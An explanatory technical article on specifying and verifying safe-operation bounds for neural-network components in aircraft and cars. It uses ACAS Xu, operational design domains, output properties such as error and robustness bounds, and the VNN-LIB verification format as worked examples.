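# Bounds of safe operation for learning-enabled components in autonomous systems

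## What does it mean to bound the safe operation of a learned component?

A learning-enabled component is a part of a vehicle, aircraft or robot whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network, which computes its outputs through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, from the Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems, uses a lane follower as its example. Engineers train a network on road images paired with what a human driver did at each moment, and the network then steers the car. This is easier than writing an image-processing controller by hand, but nobody has specified what the network should do on a road unlike those in the training images.

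A bound of safe operation fills part of that gap. It is a claim about the component that specifies a region of inputs, a property that the outputs have everywhere in that region, and the kind of evidence that supports the claim.

### Where the component sits

An autonomous machine works in a closed loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's state, a controller decides what to do, actuators such as brakes or rudders carry out the decision, and the resulting movement changes what the sensors measure next. Neema (2017) used car brakes to show how learning affects safety assurance in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers can assure the safety of a manual brake-by-wire system, but they could not do so for an automatic version that avoids collisions, in which a camera feeds a trained neural network and the controller learns the dynamics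 of the system.

Learned components can take over different parts of the control loop. Some only handle perception, like a network that detects debris on a runway, while others issue commands or advice. A component's place in the loop determines its inputs, and it is far easier to make claims about a few measured distances and speeds than about a camera image. The newest designs use large pretrained models for perception, reasoning and planning together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that designers should draw explicit assurance boundaries around such models rather than make the model itself the trusted core.

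The definition in DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the public description of the programme Neema was presenting, also covers components that keep learning while in use. Most work on certification leaves these out and assumes frozen weights, because a bound is a claim about one particular function. Changing the weights changes the function, so the old proof or test result may no longer apply.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

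Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises the standard's central principle as requiring every line of code to trace to a requirement and every requirement to trace to code. If a requirement calls for a warning when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, a reviewer can point to the line that compares the altitude with the threshold, and a tester can try values on either side of that threshold.

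Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treat it as practically impossible to map a neural network's individual weights to the functions that the network performs. Often there are also no requirements to trace those functions back to. According to Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, developers typically train these networks on labelled data without writing any, formal or informal.

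The test coverage measure in DO-178C also gives testers almost no information about a neural network. It measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, since code that no test reaches may hide unintended behaviour. This is informative for ordinary software, which has many branches. A network, however, runs nearly the same sequence of operations on every input, and differences in its behaviour come from the weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage.

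Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to avoid the traceability problem at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. Developers can hand over the trained model as a set of "low-level requirements", for which DO-178C sets no objectives at level D. The problem remains for more critical software. A bound is instead a claim about what the weights compute, made without explaining the weights themselves.

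### ACAS Xu, the standard example

Much of the research on such claims uses one set of networks. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of impending mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is the member for unmanned aircraft. Its designers treated collision avoidance as an optimisation problem and solved it offline, which produced a table of scores, one for each possible advisory in each situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still took over 2 GB. Older certified avionics required something below about 120 MB.

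So they trained a neural network to reproduce the table. It needed only 2.4 MB, but took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. To win back the time they replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which runs at any moment. The system has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Operating range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) |
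| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to own heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until vertical separation is lost | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five |

The last two inputs select one of 45 networks (nine times five), and the other five go into it. The network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). Julian and colleagues describe choosing the advisory with the highest score, but the version that most verification papers use chooses the one with the lowest. The distance and speed limits come from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*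 (Bak and Tran, 2022), which took them from the ranges of the training data.

As that title indicates, the networks are an early prototype. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made them famous by using them to demonstrate a method for proving properties of neural networks. They remain a benchmark, though no longer a hard one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the fastest tools settled many of the ACAS Xu questions in one or two seconds.

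### The general form of a bound

Write f for the function that the component computes, X for the input region and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The bound is then

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked is an example. X contains the situations in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft (ψ at least 3.10). The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's is at least 960 ft/s. Y contains every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the best. If the property holds, the network always advises a turn when a fast intruder approaches head-on at close range. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

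The formula is incomplete without the strength of the claim, which comes in three grades.

- Proved: a sound method, one that never declares a false property proved, has covered all of X, including the infinitely many points between any two test cases.
- Statistical: for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, f(x) lies in Y with probability at least 1 − ε, and the analysts hold this with confidence 1 − δ. Here ε is the failure rate they tolerate and δ the chance that their sample misled them. The claim does not identify the inputs that fail, and it lapses if operation brings a different mix of inputs.
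- Only tested: f(x) was in Y for each of the inputs that somebody tried.

Even a very large number of tests does not turn the third grade into the first. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in networks with continuous inputs. Julian and colleagues conceded the same about their own simulations.

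Researchers disagree about which grade of guarantee is worth aiming for. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that a perfect model is unlikely in any real application because failures of learned models are so easy to find, and that formal verification works only for small networks or for changes to a few input dimensions. They prefer to prove statistical guarantees. The ACAS Xu proofs do not really counter this argument, because a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units is close to the best case for verification. For such a component, though, settling for a statistical guarantee would give up a stronger claim with no benefit.

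### Four meanings of the word

Engineers use "bound" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The first is a limit on inputs, such as the 60,760 ft in the table. It defines where a guarantee about behaviour might apply, but does not itself provide one. The corresponding idea for the whole vehicle is the operational design domain, the conditions of weather, place, speed and traffic for which the designers built the vehicle.

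In the formula, Y is the limit on outputs. To check it, verification tools often compute a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from X. If that set fits inside Y, the bound holds. For example, under one ACAS Xu property, the score for "clear of conflict" must never exceed 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower.

Control engineers more often mean a set of safe states of the vehicle. Bak and Tran count a state as unsafe when the two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Whether the aircraft reach such a state depends on speeds, turn rates and a sequence of advisories, so it can't be determined from a property of a single network output. In the head-on property above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time even a strong turn shifts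 an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 ft. At equal altitude, the advice the network is proved to give therefore comes too late to restore 500 ft of separation. Bak and Tran found collisions in the closed loop, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight.

The remaining meaning is a ceiling on the probability of failure. Bensalem and colleagues connect it to a quantity from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the probability of failure on demand. With p(x) for the probability that input x occurs in operation,

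probability of failure = sum of p(x) over all inputs x on which the component is wrong.

Using 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated the whole system's probability of a near mid-air collision as 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table that the networks replaced. These estimates would need a margin for sampling error to serve as upper bounds, and they depend on the mix of encounters in the simulator. The system could also have a low overall probability of collision and still fail consistently in some rare situation. A proof over a region containing that situation would rule out such a failure.

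### Where the vocabulary comes from

DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme that August, with Neema as its manager. DARPA argued that road or flight trials alone could not establish safety. Neema's briefing cited an estimate from the research organisation RAND that such testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, and according to the announcement, simulation gave very little confidence about rare, severe events. DARPA asked for "continual assurance", meaning a provisional safety case at design time, which monitors then check and update during operation. Much of the evidence would be valid only while certain assumptions held. Neema's illustrative targets were to extend verification from no capability for learning-enabled components to systems with 100 dimensions and four to six such components, and to limit monitoring to 10% of the system's computing resources.

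The US National Science Foundation followed with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a basic research programme run in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It offered $20 million over two years and covered medicine and finance as well as vehicles. Applicants had to state in plain English what end-to-end safety meant for their system, list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold, and provide techniques for establishing it, with a plan to validate those techniques. The call acknowledged that guarantees for all possible inputs might be impossible, and it accepted empirical evidence alongside proof. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's researchers, found that the field still had no single concise definition of safety. Participants' examples ranged from a drone that never hits the ceiling to miles driven without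 an accident, which are bounds in the third and fourth senses above.

A bound gives a regulator something to check in place of the trace from requirement to code, which a learned component lacks. An operator needs the bound to know in which conditions they may rely on the component and when something else has to take over.

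## How are the permitted inputs and conditions specified?

A carmaker might offer automated driving on motorways, in daylight, at up to 80 km/h and in no more than light rain. These conditions are the car's operational design domain, and a driver can use them to judge when to take over. A bound of safe operation needs a stricter specification, a set X for which anyone can determine whether a given input belongs to it. Most of the effort goes into translating the conditions into such a set, and nobody has a complete method for components that take images as input.

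### From the vehicle to the component

The car industry has a standard format for listing permitted operating conditions, ISO 34503. Engineers fill in a table under three headings, which are scenery (fixed objects such as roads and buildings), environment (weather, radio links and satellite links) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each row marks a condition as included or excluded. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) adapted this table to aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They kept its convention that any condition missing from the table has no effect on the system. This is a large assumption, and they ask developers to validate it separately.

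The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses two terms where the car industry uses one. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which anticipates formal rules but is not itself a rule, defines the operational domain as the conditions in which the whole system must work. The operational design domain covers the conditions for only the machine-learning part, meaning the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA's operational domain therefore corresponds to the car industry's operational design domain. EASA added the second term because system-level conditions are too coarse for choosing training data. "Daytime" may be enough for a pilot, but the people who collect images also need ranges for brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

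The component's ranges are often narrower than the system's. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, show this with a flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft may fly. In their example, a learned component works during takeoff, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The designers have too little training data for takeoffs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above. At −500 ft the component is still inside its domain but the model is not, and another part of the component has to detect and handle this.

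In exceptional cases, EASA also allows a component's range to be wider than the system's if this improves the model's performance. Suppose an aircraft may approach a runway at angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. A model trained only on that range has examples on just one side of each limit. Training it on 2 to 4 degrees gives it examples on both sides without changing the aircraft's limits. One component's domain can therefore be narrower than the system's in altitude and wider in approach angle.

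### Ways to write the input region

For components that take a few measured values, the usual choice is a range for each variable, which together make a box:

X = { x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every variable i }.

Checking whether an input lies within a box, which sets a minimum and maximum for each variable, takes two comparisons per variable. However, a box admits every combination of permitted values, including combinations that are dangerous or physically impossible. The limits can also vary for the same kind of system. The ACAS Xu networks accept distances up to 60,760 ft. For a similar system, the European research project MLEAP set the limit at 185,318 ft, and Werner and colleagues set it at 122,000 ft, which is roughly the distance that two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each close in 60 seconds. Any of these limits may suit a particular design, but a proof that covers distances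 up to 60,760 ft does not cover an intruder at 100,000 ft.

A box is of little use for images, because a full range on every pixel admits every possible picture. Researchers therefore often start from one known image x₀ and allow small changes to it. The result is a norm ball:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. Under the maximum norm, L∞, this is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 0.01 lets every value change independently by up to 1% of full scale. Under the Euclidean norm, L2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them. A norm ball covers only variations of one photograph. It describes sensor noise and small deliberate tampering well but handles ordinary changes of view badly. If the camera turns just enough to shift the picture by one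 pixel, values along the edge of a white runway marking can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The new image then lies far outside the ball, although a person could hardly tell it from the old one.

Engineers can instead name the change they care about and vary its strength:

X = { T(x₀, θ) : θ in Θ }.

Here T might add the same amount θ to every pixel value, to mimic a brighter scene, or rotate the image by θ degrees. Because θ alone determines the change, the region can include a large change in brightness without also including every noise pattern of the same size. However, the region includes only the changes T can produce, and these may not match the real ones closely. For example, subtracting a constant from every pixel value darkens the image but does not reproduce the longer shadows, runway lights and increased camera noise at dusk.

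A scene generator builds the image from a description. If g is a renderer and s lists the aircraft's position, the height of the sun and the rain rate, the region is { g(s) : s in S }. This region can include views very different from any photograph, and each image is tied to the aircraft's true position, but the region contains only what the renderer can draw. In its machine learning handbook, ECSS (2024), the European space sector's standards body, considers the differences between high-fidelity simulation and real data generally very limited but hard to quantify. It sees the same difficulty with images from 3D modelling tools. Spacecraft designers often have to accept this because real data from space are scarce.

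The remaining form is a probability distribution over conditions, which any claim about a failure rate requires. Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.1% of dry images and 2% of rainy ones. If 5% of the images are rainy, it fails on about 0.2% overall. If the operator moves to a wetter region where 30% are rainy, the rate rises to 0.67%, even though the rain stays within the permitted range. ECSS warns of this kind of drift. A distribution alone does not forbid any condition, so developers normally combine it with ranges.

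### From a sentence to parameters and data

The permitted conditions for a landing aid could be specified as "daylight, light rain, runway in view". EASA's guidance describes a real landing aid, made by Daedalean for daytime visual conditions, in which a camera on the aircraft's nose sends 512 by 512 pixel colour images to a neural network. The figures below are illustrative and assume a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a runway 45 m wide.

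In the DLR method, engineers first write the system's operational domain, using its intended operation and any applicable standards. "Daylight", for example, becomes a minimum height of the sun above the horizon, such as 5 degrees. Clock times would be a poor substitute. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) illustrates "at night" with the hours from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., but several of those hours are light in a northern European June. "Light rain" becomes 0 to 2.5 mm per hour, a range that includes dry weather, which the phrase itself leaves unclear. "Runway in view" becomes a distance of 500 to 5,500 m with all four runway corners in the frame.

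The engineers then decide which of these attributes matter to the component and sort them into physical ranges, such as distance, and attributes that mainly affect the mix of data, such as the kinds of airport the aircraft visits. Werner and colleagues admit that this sorting is partly subjective.

Engineers next work out how each attribute appears in the component's input. A runway of width W at distance d has an image about f·W/d pixels wide, where f depends on the lens and is 256/tan 30° ≈ 443 pixels here. The runway is under four pixels wide at 5,500 m and ten pixels wide at 2,000 m. If the model needs ten pixels, the engineers must either end the component's range at 2,000 m or change the camera. Werner and colleagues do a similar projection for a network that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system's domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft, but the network uses only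 the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The range for that difference is ±10,000 ft, which is the combined vertical distance two aircraft would cover in a minute if they converged at 5,000 ft per minute each.

The engineers then specify the characteristics of the sensor, here brightness, contrast, blur and drops on the lens. They also look for concepts in the scene that could help or mislead the model, partly by tracing the signal's path and listing whatever it meets. For a camera, this includes rain in the air and a wet runway that reflects the sky. A straight road would count as a "false-positive concept" because the model could mistake it for a runway. Existing data sets may suggest further attributes, but Werner and colleagues warn against deriving the whole domain from a data set that may be unrepresentative. Finally, independent experts review the result.

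| Phrase | System's operational domain | Component's operational design domain | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Sun at least 5° above the horizon | Sun at least 3° above the horizon; limits on image brightness | Low, middle and high sun, both ahead and behind |
| Light rain | 0 to 2.5 mm per hour | 0 to 4 mm per hour; a minimum contrast; drops on the lens | Dry weather, drizzle and rain; wet runways after rain |
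| Runway in view | 500 to 5,500 m, four corners in frame | 500 to 2,000 m, four corners in frame | Several distance bands; many runways; roads and taxiways nearby |

The component's domain covers a narrower range of distances than the system's, but a wider range of sun and rain conditions. Between 2,000 and 5,500 m, either the system needs another source of guidance or the system's domain has to be reduced.

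The full DLR table also lists each value's source and distribution. The developers can derive a coverage requirement from these ranges. EASA suggests one method, which is to divide every range into intervals, splitting the domain into cells called hypercubes, and count the data points in each cell. With three intervals each for sun, rain, sideways position and approach angle, and four for distance, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 cells. Thirty images per cell would require 9,720 images. Adding brightness, contrast and blur at four levels each multiplies this by 64, to about 622,000. Some cells will describe impossible conditions, and the developers can remove them. Thirty consecutive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so counting landings would give a more accurate measure of coverage.

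Full cells show that the data are complete, but EASA also asks for the data to be representative, meaning that they follow the distribution expected in operation. A dataset with an equal number of images in each cell is complete but not representative, because it gives rare weather far more weight than it has in service. Developers who want both properties need to know how often each cell's conditions occur in operation so they can reweight the results.

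Werner and colleagues tested their method on a collision-avoidance system modelled on ACAS X. By their own assessment, it fully met eight of the eleven requirements they had drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. Their domain for horizontal advice has 16 attributes, compared with six in MLEAP's. One of the added attributes limits the intruder to aeroplanes, because helicopters could otherwise end up in the training data. They also criticise MLEAP for giving no distributions, the most useful column for a statistical guarantee. In their own tables, they fill in that column only for attributes that never vary and leave the rest, which is most of it, empty until the data exist.

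### Combinations and rare cases

Low sun may be acceptable on a dry runway, and rain may be acceptable under a high sun, but when the runway is wet, a low sun ahead produces glare that hides the markings. A table with one row per attribute cannot express this dependence. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format has no conditional ranges and no way to describe how conditions change over time, so a table must permit the union of all the ranges. In its guidance, EASA expects developers to state where one parameter's range depends on another's.

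A polytope, a region with flat sides, can capture simple trade-offs between variables, but not curved ones. Another option is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the recorded conditions. The hull can be too large because it can include combinations of conditions that were never recorded. For example, if the recorded flights include dry approaches with the sun low and rainy approaches with the sun high, the hull also contains moderate rain with the sun at a medium height, even if no recorded flight met those conditions.

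Christensen and colleagues avoid both problems by building the region out of the data points themselves. Around each recorded condition xᵢ they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition with closeness 0.5 to one recorded point, 0.4 to another, and almost 0 to the rest scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. It is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the developers set using held-out data and the rate at which they will tolerate wrongly excluding good conditions. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the bell-shaped functions around nearby recorded points until the score is low enough. The resulting region can bend and have holes.

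A domain built from data also inherits their gaps. It excludes harmless conditions that no aircraft has yet recorded and includes harmful ones that nobody labelled as forbidden. A paper by Werner and colleagues, which shares several authors with this work, instead derives the domain from requirements, because EASA's guidance doesn't make clear whether a domain built from data is acceptable. Such a domain seems more useful as a check on the requirements than as a replacement for them, because a disagreement between the two shows that either the data or the requirements are missing something.

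Rare cases need separate treatment. Kaakai and colleagues call a data point an edge case if exactly one parameter is at its limit, and place feasible corner cases at the vertices of the domain, where several parameters are at their limits. A box-shaped domain with eight parameters has 2⁸ = 256 corners, few enough to test individually. But many rare cases are far from any corner; in the glare example, the sun is only fairly low and there is only a little rain.

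Overall accuracy can hide such cases. If 50 of 10,000 test images show low light and the model fails on all 50, it can still score 99.5%. ECSS therefore recommends testing "slices", in which developers pick out a critical part of the domain, such as the darkest images, collect more data if there are too few, and measure performance there separately. This method only covers slices that somebody has thought of.

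Errors in the data can also fall inside the permitted ranges. Kaakai and colleagues call these inliers and give wrong units as a typical cause. In Werner and colleagues' paper, for example, the caption to MLEAP's domain gives aircraft speeds of up to 1,200 feet per minute, or about 12 knots. The ACAS Xu networks use feet per second, and a check on the numerical range alone would not reveal the difference.

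### A few parameters, hundreds of thousands of pixel values

The landing aid's domain has about ten parameters. Its input has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, and an uncropped camera image can have many millions. Write s for the conditions in the table and w for everything else that affects the picture, such as the colour of the fields, the wear on the markings and the shadow of a hangar. The image is then

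x = g(s, w).

An approach is inside the domain if s is in S. But the network's output depends on the image x, which also depends on w, and nobody has specified limits for w. Two approaches with the same sun, rain and distance can produce a grey strip among green fields and a grey strip among grey warehouses. If all the training images came from the countryside, the second image is unlike anything in the training data, even though the approach satisfies every row of the table.

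Kaakai and colleagues call such a data point a novelty, meaning that it is inside the domain as written but would have been outside if the domain had included some missing parameter. Developers can add the parameter once they discover it, which deals with warehouses but not with novelties caused by parameters they have yet to discover. EASA concedes that simple parameters may be "too shallow" for images and that it is impossible to codify every background. Werner and colleagues also point out that developers do not know which patterns in the data a deep network relies on, so they cannot be sure which ones to list.

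One response is to examine the images directly. EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The developers of the Daedalean system used ODIN, a published method that detects unfamiliar images with a neural network. Similar detectors can run as monitors during operation. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method, arguing that a detector would need its own training, safety case and operational design domain. This is a fair objection to relying on a detector alone, but one can still be useful as a second check because the table of conditions cannot register an unfamiliar background.

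The gap also limits what a proof can cover. The ECSS handbook uses the term "bounding region" for the set of outputs that a verification tool computes. With A for the allowed inputs and B for the bounding region, which should be as small as possible, the check is

f(A) ⊆ B ⊆ safe zone.

For ACAS Xu, A is a box of distances, angles and speeds that engineers can write down directly. For the landing aid, A has to be a set of images, but the domain consists of sun heights, rain rates and distances. A can be a norm ball, a range of brightness or the output of a renderer. Each of these contains only some of the images that a camera could record in daylight and light rain with the runway in view, and the proof does not apply to the rest.

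## What must the outputs satisfy, and where do those requirements come from?

The other half of a bound is Y, the set of acceptable outputs. Engineers can sometimes take Y from a data sheet, as with a rudder that turns no further than 30 degrees. Usually they must derive it from what the whole vehicle has to do, and Y then changes with the situation. For example, a distance estimate that is 10 m too long does no harm at walking pace but can cause a crash at motorway speed.

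### Kinds of output property

The simplest output property keeps a value within fixed limits:

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in X.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, gives the example of a network whose output angle must stay between −90 and +90 degrees. One line of ordinary code can enforce this by clipping the output, so a proof is hardly needed. A proof is more useful when the limits depend on the input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes such "if-then" properties for a Collins Aerospace network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. If the sensor readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a matching range.

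For a network that scores alternatives, the order of the scores matters more than their values. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the network commands a turn whenever

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Katz and colleagues proved this property for fast head-on encounters. Any turn satisfies it, including one in the wrong direction. They also proved a stricter property for one of the networks in *Reluplex*, which requires "strong right" to have the lowest score of all five when an intruder 250 to 400 ft away approaches from the left.

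Robustness requires the classification to stay the same when the input changes slightly:

class(x) = class(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. Around one input, they proved that the advisory stays the same for δ = 0.025 and found an input that changes it for δ = 0.05. Around three others, it stayed the same up to 0.1, the largest value they tried. These results don't show that the advisory was right. A useful classifier also can't be robust everywhere. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out that if every input had to share its class with all its neighbours, the network would have to put all inputs in the same class. Agogino and colleagues therefore exempt the boundaries between classes, where the answer is supposed to change.

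When the network estimates a physical quantity, the natural property is a maximum error:

|f(x) − d| ≤ e,

where d is the true value. To check this, the verifier has to know d, and a camera image does not contain it as a number. One benchmark in the 2025 competition solves the problem by putting an image generator in front of the network. The generator takes a distance and four values that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The tool then checks that the distance the network predicts stays close to the one the generator received.

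A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change with the input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′ in X.

If the output is in metres, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the Lipschitz bound L is 100 under the maximum norm, then changing every pixel by up to 0.01 moves the estimate by at most 1 m. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a related property, that any two inputs within δ of each other receive scores within ε of each other. The proof needed two copies of the network side by side and had to cover the whole input domain, and they managed it only for small networks. A Lipschitz bound also needs an accuracy requirement, because a network that always outputs "40 m" has L = 0. Monotonicity also compares two inputs. For example, an estimate of remaining life should not rise when the only change in the readings is more wear.

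Other requirements concern a sequence of outputs. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every moment") and F ("at some moment") to ordinary logic. One of the NASA examples says that a network's output should not fluctuate:

G( |z(t) − z(t−1)| ≤ θ ).

Unlike a Lipschitz bound, this limits the jump between consecutive outputs however much the input has changed. That can be wrong for a distance estimate, because when a car rounds a bend and a stationary lorry comes into view, the true distance to the nearest obstacle drops suddenly and the estimate should too. In another NASA example, an image arrives every 0.2 seconds and the component must correctly classify at least half of the images in each second, which means at least three out of five. This tolerates isolated mistakes, so it suits a system that combines several images before it acts.

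### From a stopping distance to an error bound

Aircraft engineers derive requirements for each system from the function of the whole aircraft, and then derive requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software from those of the systems. Agogino and colleagues give an example of a top-level requirement, that the probability of a taxiing aircraft straying more than 8 m from the centreline must be at most 0.001. It is difficult to calculate what this requires of the network that estimates the aircraft's position. The calculation is simple enough to do in full for a car braking for a stationary obstacle.

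Let the car travel at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), take t = 0.5 s to react and then slow down at a = 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

v·t + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

The system requirement is that the car stops before the obstacle. Suppose the car brakes when the estimated distance falls to 50 m. If the estimate is e metres too high at that moment, the true distance is only 50 − e. This must be at least 43.3 m, so

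e ≤ 50 − 43.3 = 6.7 m.

The requirement on the network is therefore f(x) − d ≤ 6.7 m. It limits only overestimates, because an underestimate makes the car brake early, which does not cause it to hit the obstacle. Early braking annoys passengers and endangers the car behind, so designers would add a separate limit on underestimates.

The bound is also stricter than necessary at long range. An overestimate of 20 m does no harm when the obstacle is 100 m away, since the car should not be braking yet. The estimate only has to have fallen to 50 m by the time the true distance is 43.3 m. However, if images arrive every 0.2 seconds, the car can travel 4 m before the next estimate. Unless the reaction time already includes this delay, the permitted error shrinks to 2.7 m.

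A network can have a low average error, or a high overall accuracy, and still fail in rare cases. Suppose it overestimates the distance to 99 obstacles out of 100 by 0.5 m, and to the other one, a grey lorry, by 20 m. The mean error is only about 0.7 m, but the car doesn't start to react to the lorry until it is 30 m away, and hits it at about 12.6 m/s. Agogino and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures for learned models are hard to relate to safety objectives.

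The permitted error also depends on the car's speed and how hard it can brake. The table uses the same 50 m threshold and 0.5 s reaction time, and adds a slippery road on which the car slows at only 4 m/s².

| Speed | Permitted overestimate at 6 m/s² | Permitted overestimate at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 36.7 m | 32.5 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 23.8 m | 14.4 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 6.7 m | none; the car needs 60 m to stop |
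| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | none; the car needs 64.6 m to stop | none; the car needs 90.6 m to stop |

Where the table shows "none", the car would brake too late even with a perfect estimate. This happens above about 21.7 m/s on the dry road and 18.1 m/s on the slippery one. Improving the network can't help at those speeds, so the designers have to change the threshold or limit the speed.

A threshold that varies with speed is more sensible. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool for checking systems part by part, does something similar for a simplified emergency braking system. The car brakes fully when the estimated distance is at most a buffer distance plus the greatest error allowed in the estimate. In the present example, a network with a proven error limit of 5 m would need a threshold of 48.3 m at 20 m/s and 69.6 m at 25 m/s. This reverses the earlier calculation, because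 the network's accuracy now determines the car's behaviour, and a less accurate network means earlier braking. The 5 m limit also becomes harder to meet as speed increases, because it is a smaller share of the stopping distance (11.5% at 20 m/s, 7.7% at 25 m/s) and distant objects take up fewer pixels.

### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

Verification tools need the two halves of a bound in one statement. The condition on the inputs is the precondition, the condition on the outputs is the postcondition, and the claim is that the precondition implies the postcondition. Most tools read such claims in a text format called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its new version. In that format, part of the ACAS Xu head-on property looks like this, leaving aside any scaling of the inputs:

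```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 1500.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1800.0))
...
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4]))
```

The first two assertions limit the distance to the intruder, and the omitted lines limit the angles and speeds. The last four require "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score, which the property forbids. The file therefore describes a failure, and the tool searches for an input that produces it. "Satisfiable" means the tool has found a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the property holds.

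The older version of the format had no precise definition, and Roy and colleagues report that different tools implemented incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so properties that compare two inputs required workarounds, such as merging two copies of the network into one file. Version 2.0 lets the user declare a second copy directly. The word "real" in the example means that the tool may treat the network's arithmetic as exact. The deployed network rounds its numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for it.

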